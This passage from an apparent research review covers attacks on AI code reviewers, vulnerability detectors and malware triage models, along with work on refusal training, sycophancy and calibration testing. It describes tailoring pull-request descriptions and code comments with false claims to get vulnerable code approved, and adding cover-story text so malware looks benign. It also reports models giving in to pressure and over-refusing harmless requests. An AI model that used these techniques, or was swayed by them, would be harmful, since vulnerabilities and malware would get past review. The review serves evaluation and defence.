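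One approved description included a supposed mathematical proof that the restored vulnerability could not exist, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. False claims like this belong to the third grade of manipulation, but unlike an invented award, the reviewer could have checked this proof against the code it was given. In the one case where the attack failed, CodeRabbit objected every time to a command that runs text as program code, whatever the description said about it.

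Attackers have the advantage because they can test their changes before submitting them. An attacker can copy an open-source project, run the same review tool privately for less than $2 an attempt, and submit only a version that has passed, so the project's maintainers never see the failures.

The attacker needs revisions that raise a description's chance of approval, not just more attempts, because the real review is independent of the private ones. A description with a 14% chance of approval still has a 14% chance after it has passed once in private. Repeat reviews suggest that the revisions did raise the chance. When Alexopoulos and colleagues submitted each approved pull request five more times, Claude Code approved it again in 76% of reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%.

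They also tested the attack without feedback from earlier reviews, generating ten new descriptions for each of the 17 changes that had needed revision. Only 14% of these descriptions passed Claude Code and 4% passed CodeRabbit. At least one description passed for seven of the changes, but none of those held up in all five repeat reviews. Removing the text restored every rejection that the successful attacks had reversed, which shows that the text was responsible.

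In this study, the attacker used the same model as the Claude Code reviewer, which may have made the attacker's arguments more convincing to that reviewer. The study also didn't test whether the descriptions would fool human maintainers, who would normally have to approve such a change too.

A study of code comments found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, had a language model write new code with a vulnerability that makes a program use a missing value, which can crash it. They kept the 125 programs that passed checks that they worked and contained the fault. The attacker then added comments to hide the fault from four detectors built on small or older models. The table gives the percentage of previously detected vulnerabilities that each detector then passed as safe.

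| Detector | Underlying model | One fixed comment | First tailored comments | After up to five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 10.5 | 81.7 | 97.4 |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 62.8 | 91.2 |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6 | 43.2 | 95.5 |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 17.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The fixed comment said only that the value was not missing, and the detectors often dismissed this as something the code didn't guarantee. The tailored comments countered the detector's reason for flagging the code, usually with a false claim about a part of the program it couldn't see. Tailoring can therefore explain much of the apparent conflict with Thornton's result, but probably not all of it, because Thornton also tested stronger models on different vulnerabilities.

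The adaptive attacker also had many more chances. It tried ten styles of comment in each round, for up to 60 reviews per vulnerability, and succeeded as soon as one review called the code safe. Its success rates therefore don't measure how likely a given comment is to work in a single review. A detector that randomly cleared vulnerable code in 4% of reviews would have about a 91% chance of doing so at least once in 60. Luck can't explain all the successes, though, since the detectors often repeated the false claims in their reasoning.

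VulTrial's design helped the attackers. It has several copies of a model debate each suspected fault, with one copy playing the code's author and defending the code. In about 30% of the successful attacks, the copy looking for faults still objected, but the copy playing the author used the attacker's comment to win the argument.

### Malware analysts that keep the label but lower the alarm

The other *ALIBI* paper is about malware. Security teams receive more suspicious files than they can examine closely, so some use a language model to sort them. The model returns a verdict and a confidence score based on technical details and text extracted from a program, and whoever wrote the program controls much of that text.

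In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) added text to malicious programs to present them as part of a legitimate security product. The text never runs, so the programs behaved as before. It left their suspicious features visible but gave them an innocent explanation, since real security software may also monitor the keyboard or record the screen.

The main test used 35 malicious Windows programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly labelled before the change. The possible verdicts, from least to most urgent, were benign, unknown, suspicious and malicious.

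| Model | Called benign | Any verdict below malicious | Average fall in confidence when the verdict stayed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0.074 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0.019 |

With Gemini, direct commands to call the file benign worked on none of the 35 programs, while the cover story worked on 30. A model can therefore resist prompt injection in the narrow sense and still accept a false explanation of the evidence.

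Neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.7 changed any program's label to "benign". But changing a label from malicious to suspicious can still delay a program's examination, because analysts often work through files in order of severity. Suppose a team can examine 50 files a day and receives 40 marked malicious and 100 marked suspicious. It examines all 40 malicious files and only ten of the suspicious ones. Malware marked suspicious therefore has a 10% chance of being examined that day, when it would certainly have been examined if marked malicious. The delay gives it more time to do damage.

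Lower confidence can have a similar effect even when the verdict stays the same. If the team prioritizes files with confidence above 0.90, a fall of 0.07 could take a program from 0.95 to 0.88 and out of the priority group. Claude's average fall of 0.02 would rarely matter.

The figures for GPT and Claude probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 programs based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them less than malicious even without the added text. GPT-5.5 Pro called nine programs suspicious both with and without it.

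The cover story also had to fit the program. Many of the 40 malicious Linux programs tested resembled software for taking over household devices. A similar story about a security product led Gemini to rate 16 of the 40 benign, but GPT-5.5 Pro rated only one below malicious and Claude Opus 4.7 only three. Versions with contradictory details could backfire by leading a model to flag the program as possibly disguised.

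Attackers have also tried to influence AI malware detection outside the laboratory. In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers found scripts written to manipulate the company's detection systems, according to its *Adversarial deception* (2026). Cloudflare describes the technique as hiding instructions in data, so at least some of these attempts were prompt injections. The company then tested seven models on 100 malicious scripts. Mitchell's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that success depended less on blunt manipulation than on the ratio of deceptive comments to code.

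### Models check alarms more than assurances

Most of these attacks present something dangerous to a model as safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models are equally ready to accept that something safe is dangerous. They built a program-analysis tool that writes notes about risky operations in C and C++ code, such as whether the code checks a number before using it. Because they controlled the notes, they could compare true and false notes about the same operation.

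The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerabilities in a set of 83 functions when given true notes about the code, but 64% when given false assurances that a missing check was present. False alarms about fixed code backfired, because a warning that a check was missing led the model to look for the check and find it. It correctly cleared 79% of 67 fixed functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

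False assurances did not mislead deepseek-flash with reasoning or qwen-plus, two models that flagged most functions anyway. The researchers therefore recorded a prediction before testing seven more models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3, three versions of Qwen3.7 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. On average, assurances moved verdicts 16 percentage points further than alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models.

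This difference complicates the idea that misleading context only changes a model's willingness to flag code. If that were the only effect, the model should follow claims that code is safe and claims that it is dangerous about equally. Part of the difference may still come from how often the models flagged code to begin with, since a model that already flags nearly everything can't flag much more when told the code is dangerous.

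False alarms may also be easier to disprove than false assurances. A model can disprove an alarm by finding the check reported missing, but to disprove an assurance it has to notice that a check is absent, and Fox and colleagues' judges often missed omissions of this kind. However, the false assurances in Liu and Gao's experiment cited a specific line of code, so a model could have disproved them by reading that line.

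Showing deepseek-chat all of the analysis tool's correct notes raised its accuracy by about 2 percentage points, which was not a significant gain. But notes that wrongly said the code was safe, as someone hiding a vulnerability would want them to, did real harm to the model's accuracy.

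## Why does refusal-focused safety training miss these attacks?

The code reviewers and malware analysts in these experiments had nothing to refuse, because reviewing code and approving it are both permitted. Refusal training therefore has little bearing on whether the approval was right.

### What refusal training rewards

Developers start with two sets of requests. They pair each harmful request with a refusal and each harmless one with an answer, then adjust the model to make those responses more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

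α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless requests),

where each loss falls as the paired response becomes more probable. A larger α makes the model harder to jailbreak but may make it less reliable on ordinary tasks. Some developers use reinforcement learning instead, in which the model writes its own responses and a rule scores each one on whether it is harmful.

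The question about which pump to buy is harmless, so training favours answering it. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads the maker's selective report and responds ten times. Six recommend the pump that failed most of its trials, and four ask about the missing trials. None is harmful, so a rule that checks only for harm gives them all the same score. Reinforcement learning typically makes a response more probable when it scores above the average for that request. Here every score equals the average, so the assistant learns nothing about which responses were better.

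Training on paired answers is slightly different, because the model learns to imitate a particular answer. If a developer paired the selective report with a reply asking for the other six trials, the model could learn something about selected evidence. But developers include harmless pairs to preserve the model's general abilities, and they often use Alpaca, a broad collection of everyday instructions.

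This argument is an inference from the training objective, and it applies only to refusal training. Developers also train models on maths, code and human preferences, and some of that training rewards correct conclusions. That training may make a judge harder to manipulate, even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

Treating manipulated reports as harmful requests wouldn't solve the problem either, because an assistant that refused to assess the pump would leave the buyer without advice. It should instead give a cautious estimate and ask for the missing results.

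### Where refusal sits inside a model

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's average activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt, on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made the models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

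In the largest model from each of five families, removing the refusal direction changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school maths by at most 1.5 percentage points. Removing refusal barely affected reasoning, so adding it probably does little to improve reasoning.

However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that its questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to topics that models refuse. The drop could also mean that refusal and resistance to falsehoods overlap a little. Their tests didn't include manipulated verdicts, so they can't settle the question.

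A model also represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the end of a user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Activations at the end of the full prompt, which includes fixed formatting after the request, grouped by whether the model refused.

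To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which the researchers took as a sign that the model's judgment of harm had not changed.

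The second result is weaker than the first, because models also use the word "No" to refuse. In the LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. If so, it would favour "No" whether or not the model represented the request as harmful.

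*HARC* (2026) builds on this work and tries to couple the two directions, so that a model refuses more reliably when it detects harm. That could help against jailbreaks, but a model could detect harm perfectly and still recommend the wrong pump, because the question is harmless.

Later work also found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's abilities.

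Withholding a verdict because six trials are missing is closer to declining an underspecified request than a dangerous one, so training on safety refusals may not teach a judge to do it. But the kinds of refusal are not fully separate, because steering a model along the direction for any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing what it should and refusing too much.

The format of a judge's task can weaken refusal further, since many judges must reply with a letter, label or score. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without answer options. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they usually refused the same questions in open form. The instruction to answer with a letter was the main cause.

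In Llama, the activations for multiple-choice questions were about as far from the refusal direction as those for harmless text. Removing that direction barely changed which letter the model chose. This is the most direct evidence that refusal is separate from the content of a verdict, although it comes from two small models answering exam questions. Epifantsev and colleagues also cite an experiment by Góral and colleagues in which every option was wrong. Models with alignment training tended to pick one anyway, and abstained less readily than models without it. A judge that must choose between two bad products could make the same mistake.

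### Refusal follows the wording of a request

Even on harmful requests, refusal training can teach a model to react to the wrong features. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. Most parts of the request, such as asking for help or creating a video, are harmless. But training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the harmless parts can become what they call refusal triggers.

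To test this, the researchers used GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from training requests and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of the cleaned-up ones. When harmless requests carried 80% of the weight in training, it refused 71%, but only 45% after the researchers reworded them to be much less like the originals.

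Refusal can spread to harmless requests. When the researchers used Alpaca as the harmless set, the retrained model refused 96% of school maths problems in a test set. When they used harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, it refused 1% of the problems, but it also answered somewhat more harmful requests. These were small models with narrow extra training, so the figures show what the objective can teach but don't establish how commercial models behave.

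*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that training a model to refuse one request also changes its response to others, with a larger effect on requests the model treats as more similar. A pump maker's report resembles an ordinary business document, so refusal should rarely spread to it. If it did, the model would refuse to assess the report rather than judge it more accurately.

Recent commercial models also respond strongly to how someone presents a request. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four of them to write misleading replies to 80 claims, for example by attacking the speaker or changing the subject. The table shows how often two of the models refused.

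| How the request was presented | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| For a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| With a stated intent to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 |
| As teaching examples from a debate coach | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused about 1% of requests or fewer under every presentation in the table.

The claim itself affected refusal much less than its presentation did. Averaged over all four models, refusal rates ranged from 19.3% to 30.3% depending on the claim, a spread of 11 percentage points. Two of the models almost never refuse, so the spread for Claude and GPT together is about 22 points, still far smaller than GPT-5.5's swing of nearly 100 points between presentations.

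Kanke concludes that refusal depends on surface features of the request. Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. A stated intent to manipulate is a good reason to refuse, and in the teaching examples the models named the fallacy 89–99% of the time, which makes the text less useful for deception. But a seller has no reason to state an intent to manipulate, so a model that relies on stated intent will get no warning.

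### Why the usual scores look perfect

Researchers often evaluate refusal training by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. They also measure how many harmless requests the model refuses, to check whether it has become too cautious. Xue and colleagues calculate both figures by searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests and answers 100 harmless ones, all of which ask for product recommendations. A seller's selective report leads the model to recommend the wrong product every time. The model still gets perfect scores, with a 0% attack success rate and a 0% refusal rate on harmless requests.

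Arditi and colleagues also used a second model to check whether responses contained harmful content. This check catches failures that a phrase search misses, but it would pass all 100 recommendations because advice to buy a pump is not harmful text. An evaluator has to compare each recommendation with the evidence to detect the failure.

### Does training for helpfulness make it worse?

Developers also train models to give responses that people find helpful, which could encourage sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of truth. Insistence alone adds no evidence for a false claim, so if a model agrees because the user keeps insisting, the user has manipulated its judgment.

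*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this over long conversations. Another model played a mistaken user who objected to each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. There were 100 questions containing a false factual assumption and 100 containing a stereotype. A model was counted as collapsing if it stated the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model collapsed.

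| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 | Stereotype, within 5 | Stereotype, within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and it agreed with a human annotator on 88 of 100 sampled replies.

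Models often gave in even when their reasoning still contained the right answer. Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning in cases where models gave in to false factual claims. The correct position still appeared in 83% of the cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in half of those for Claude. GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning was not available.

All four models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Tang and colleagues attribute this to training, which explicitly penalises endorsing stereotypes but has no equivalent objective for keeping to a correct fact under pressure. This explanation is close to the argument from the refusal objective, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. Some replies that resisted collapse still gave bad advice, because they recommended acting on a stereotype without stating it as true.

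Results from an earlier generation of models fit the explanation less well. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade six models out of their answers over several turns. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer on 88% of questions about hateful content, 84% of general factual questions and 43% of medical ones. Llama 3.3 70B kept its answer on only 7% of the questions about hateful content, but 45% of the factual ones. Safety training on a topic therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer under persuasion. Asking models to state their confidence made them abandon their answers sooner.

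Even mild pressure can sway a model. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when a user only asked whether they were sure. When the user asserted something false, they reversed 13% to 27.5% of their correct judgments, with OpenAI's o3 at 18%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) studied five models that handle both images and text, and found that plain statements swayed their reasoning more than appeals to authority or to what other people think.

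These studies show that models give way, but they don't show that training for helpfulness is the cause. Tang and colleagues tested a small model, Olmo-3-7B, before and after post-training, but the earlier version often just repeated the same reply, so the two versions' scores can't be compared fairly.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, in which training models to be warm made them significantly more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the users expressed emotion. In SPINE, models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic, although the simulated user chose when to use each. Rewarding a pleasing manner can therefore make the problem worse, though rewarding useful, accurate work need not. A grader who can't check the answer can easily confuse the two.

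Training can also reduce sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used a reward designed to do this. In five models, the reward made sycophancy toward an answer hinted at in the prompt less frequent by 15 to 17 percentage points. It reduced giving way to a follow-up challenge by only 0 to 4 points, so success against one form of pressure may not carry over to another.

These rates also don't apply directly to a judge reading a product listing, because the seller isn't the model's user. They are more relevant when an interested party can argue with the judge, as a student might with an automated grader.

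### Safe completions and the new Model Spec

OpenAI has already moved away from training models only to refuse or comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3, which OpenAI had trained with refusals, gave technical details about setting off fireworks in response to one request but refused to give the same details when the wording sounded more suspicious. The paper's alternative is to train a model to give as much help as it safely can, and OpenAI used this approach in GPT-5.

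For each response, one grader gives a safety score *s* and another gives a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*, so a seriously unsafe response receives zero reward however helpful it is. A refusal can still receive a good reward if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives.

In the pump example, this reward could favour or discourage a sound verdict. A confident recommendation and a request for the missing trials are both safe, so *s* = 1 for each. If the grader finds the recommendation more useful, it might give it *h* = 0.9 and the request 0.7, and training would favour the manipulated answer. A grader with the full record might instead give the recommendation 0.1. Unlike a score based only on harm, this reward can therefore reflect whether the verdict is sound. But the graders in OpenAI's method judge from the prompt and the response, so they would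 have read the same selective report.

In practice, this training used safety-related prompts, so it would not have included a question about pumps. The evaluation also used safety-related prompts, about 9,000 of them from ChatGPT, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and private data. Yuan and colleagues found that safe completions made responses more helpful, and safer when a request could have either a good or a bad purpose. They graded whether each response broke a policy and how useful it seemed for the user's stated goal, but not whether an interested party had swayed the model's verdict.

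The company's more recent change concerns judgment more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the document that describes how its models should behave, partly so that they exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised Spec says models should be truthful about their uncertainty. It also adds guidance on using context to understand people's intentions and preferences. This guidance should help a model work out what a buyer wants, but deciding how far to trust a seller is a different skill.

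The change may be modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and says many of its new examples have answers too obvious to guide a model in hard cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revision and that it is exploring new training methods. No published test seems to show whether the revision makes verdicts harder to manipulate.

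The claim that refusal training does nothing to make a model's verdicts sounder rests on the training objective and on indirect evidence from models' activations. A researcher could test it by extending Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which compared two models that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. The researcher could add a third model with no safety training, give all three the pump maker's selective report and the full record, and compare how often each model's verdict flips between the two.

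## How can calibrated judgment be tested when the context is adversarial?

A model may have good reason to give different verdicts on the selective report and the full record, because six failed trials do count against a pump. Comparing the two verdicts is therefore not enough to test its judgment. A test also needs one context that should not change the verdict, another that should, and a known right answer in each.

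### One case, three contexts

Suppose a researcher asks a judge, in separate sessions, how likely a certain pump is to be durable. In the neutral context, the judge learns only that half of such pumps are durable. The manipulative context adds praise that every maker writes about its own pumps, so the praise has a likelihood ratio of 1. The informative context replaces the praise with a pass from the independent inspector from the earlier example. That pass has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

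| Judge | Neutral | With praise | With the inspector's pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Stubborn | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Credulous | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Overreacting | 50% | 50% | 95% |

Without the inspector's pass, the stubborn judge looks as good as the sound one. Without the praise, the credulous judge does.

The size of an update matters too. The weight a judge placed on the evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its odds changed, divided by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A judge that moves from 50% to 60% has multiplied its odds by 1.5 when the evidence warranted multiplying them by 3, so its weight is log 1.5/log 3, or about 0.37. The sound judge's weight is 1, and the overreacting judge's is about 2.7.

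Some manipulative contexts carry a little information, so the right answer differs slightly from the right answer in a neutral context. For example, a reader who knows how the drug seller picked three positive trials out of ten should move from 50% to 55%. The researcher has to work out the right answer before running the test.

Exact target probabilities are easiest to find in artificial problems, such as those in which Shao and colleagues calculated every posterior, but life tables provide them for a more natural question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduced LifeEval, a test that gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model estimates the person's age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government tables give the true probability. For the one-year range,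 11 models gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. LifeEval has no manipulative context, but a researcher could add one. An irrelevant story about the person should not change the model's answer, while the information that the person has reached 80 should change it by an amount that can be calculated from the tables.

The researcher should also run each context many times. Suppose a judge approves a pump in 60% of neutral runs and in 80% of runs with praise. A neutral run and a praised run will disagree 44% of the time, while two neutral runs will disagree 48% of the time. The flip rate is therefore below its baseline even though praise raised approvals by 20 percentage points, so researchers need to report the direction of the change as well as the number of flips. A paraphrase baseline like the one in FRAGILE accounts for the effect of harmless rewording, which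 reruns of identical text can't.

### Tests that reward stubbornness

Many tests of whether models resist pressure never give them valid evidence for changing their answers. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions along with false claims backed by supposed authorities. GPT-5 followed the false claim 4% of the time, GPT-4 80% and the small Qwen 2.5-1.5B 94%. The weak models also grew less confident in the right answer and more confident in the false one. GPT-5's 4% is a good result if the model would also accept a well-supported correction, but a model that never changed its answer would do even better on this test, scoring 0%.

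In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured both resistance to pressure and openness to correction. They added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. In half of the questions for their main comparison, the model had started with a wrong answer and the claim supported the right one. Claude Opus 5 resisted most claims whatever their source, including ones that could have corrected its mistakes. It adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time from the user and 98% from a trustworthy source. A test using only users' claims would have made Opus look far more robust than Sonnet.

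Sonnet's 98% is not simply a virtue either, since a dishonest seller can also claim to have a trustworthy source.

Shapira and colleagues also tried system prompts that told the models not to defer to users. The models followed other sources less too, although the prompts never mentioned them, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found a similar trade-off for methods that retrain a model and methods that adjust it while it runs. An evaluator who measured only deference to users would record the loss of responsiveness as an improvement.

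*Pressure, What Pressure?* splits calibrated judgment under pressure into two formal requirements. Under pressure independence, adding an unsupported claim of authority should not change the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Evidence responsiveness rules out models that meet the first requirement by ignoring the context altogether.

CoPE-Bench, a benchmark from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), comes close to the three-context design. It has six versions of each of 300 test questions. One is neutral. Two add a user's unsupported claim, for either the right answer or a wrong one. Two add a document that supports either the usual answer or a different one. The sixth combines a wrong claim with a conflicting document. The user and the document favour different answers, so the reply shows whether the model kept its original answer, followed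 the user or followed the document. On the sixth version, an unmodified model followed the document 44% of the time and the user 22.5%.

CoPE-Bench counts following the document as correct even when the document is false, because the researchers altered facts to create the conflict. This is a fair way to test whether a model uses what it reads, but in an adversarial setting the same rule would give full marks to a judge that believed a seller's forged certificate. The informative context in an adversarial test must therefore come from a source that the judge has good reason to trust.

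### Open-mindedness in MillStone

Many disputes have no agreed right answer, but an evaluator can still measure how far arguments move a model. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) took 107 controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and reworded the questions neutrally. Models took a position with no arguments, equal numbers of arguments on each side, three arguments against one, and arguments on one side only. People had written all the arguments, and none was meant to influence an AI. The researchers ran each set of arguments 15 times with each of six wordings of the question, in random order.

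A model's open-mindedness score rises only when arguments flip its most common position. Each flip adds the change in the share of answers taking that position, multiplied by 1 if the arguments were one-sided, 2 if they were three-to-one and 3 if they were balanced. Suppose a model favours a policy in 67% of runs, but in only 14% after reading three arguments against it and one for it. That adds 0.53 × 2 = 1.06 out of a possible 9, or about 12 points out of 100. The five models that answered every question averaged between 5.2 (Llama 3.1 405B) and 7.1 (Claude Opus 4) out of 100. On the ten most divisive issues, which four more models also answered, Grok 3 scored highest, at 10.6.

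Triedman and Shmatikov say that no score is right or wrong, and that the score also measures how easily someone could manipulate a model's opinions. The score also gives the most weight to opinions that flip after balanced arguments, but a judge with a well-founded view may have no reason to abandon it after hearing equal numbers of arguments from both sides.

When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, it opposed the Act in every run. Adding a single argument in favour cut that to 6.7% of runs. An attacker could easily sway a model that gives one dissenting document so much weight by slipping one into its search results. Llama 3.1 8B moved 12.2 percentage points towards a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban, which is hard to defend as a response to evidence.

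MillStone also shows why an evaluator should count refusals separately. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of neutral runs. Its refusals disappeared when the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones. So a model's share of yes answers can rise because it has stopped refusing, even if no argument persuaded it.

### Why good calibration is not enough

When outcomes are known, the Brier score measures the quality of stated probabilities. It is the average of

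(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Suppose a judge assesses 100 reports of security holes. It gives 50 of them a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those are real. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.1, and five of those are real. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is

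(45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.81 + 45 × 0.01)/100 = 0.09.

An attacker who wants real holes to stay open now adds reassuring text to the 45 real ones that the judge rated 0.9, which lowers each to 0.5. The score becomes

(45 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.81 + 45 × 0.01)/100 = 0.198.

That is still better than answering 0.5 every time, but the damage is much worse than you would guess from the score. A team that investigates every report rated above 0.6 used to investigate 50, of which 45 were real, and now investigates five, none of which are real.

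The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator groups the answers by stated probability, finds the gap between each group's average probability and the share of its answers that turned out true, and averages the gaps, weighting them by group size. In the example, this error rises from 0 to 0.27, so it reveals the attack if the evaluator measures it on the attacked reports. A developer who measures it only on honest reports would still publish an error of 0.

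Averaging can also hide an attack. If an attacker reaches one in 20 batches of reports, the overall Brier score rises only from 0.09 to about 0.095.

An attack can even leave calibration perfect. If the attacker pushed all 100 answers to 0.5, the calibration error would be zero because half the reports are real, but the judge could no longer tell a real hole from a false alarm, and its Brier score would rise to 0.25. Evaluators therefore need to score attacked cases separately and measure how well the judge tells true cases from false ones.

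### Separating ability from threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, provides such a measure. It treats a judge as forming an impression of how suspicious each case looks, and flagging the case if the impression passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

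sensitivity *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge that catches 90% of true cases and flags 10% of false ones has a *d′* of about 2.6 and a *c* of 0. A negative *c* means the judge flags cases readily.

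The table applies these formulas to three of the models from the code-review experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, where prompts included claims that files were safe. Hits are flags on vulnerable files, and false alarms are flags on fixed ones.

| Model and prompt | Hits (%) | False alarms (%) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 97.2 | 96.8 | 0.06 | −1.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told safe | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.93 |
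| Claude Sonnet 4.5, neutral | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.23 | −1.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told safe | 75.5 | 54.9 | 0.57 | −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, neutral | 95.7 | 88.0 | 0.54 | −1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, told safe | 88.8 | 71.2 | 0.66 | −0.89 |

GPT-4o-mini's threshold moved by almost four units, while its sensitivity stayed close to zero. With about 250 files of each kind, each of its *d′* values has a margin of error of about ±0.45, so neither differs clearly from zero. A *d′* of 0.06 means that, given one vulnerable file and one fixed file, the model would pick the vulnerable one about 52% of the time.

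The verdicts hardly separated the two kinds of file, so the original 97.2% barely measured detection. The drop to 3.6% is therefore not the large loss of ability it appears to be, because there was little ability to begin with.

Even so, the attack did harm. A minority of GPT-4o-mini's original flags on vulnerable files named the real fault, and that number fell to eight when the prompt said the files were safe. Signal detection theory uses only the verdicts, not the reasons for them, so an evaluator should also check whether each flag names the right fault. A flag for the wrong reason can still be useful if it leads a person to look at the file.

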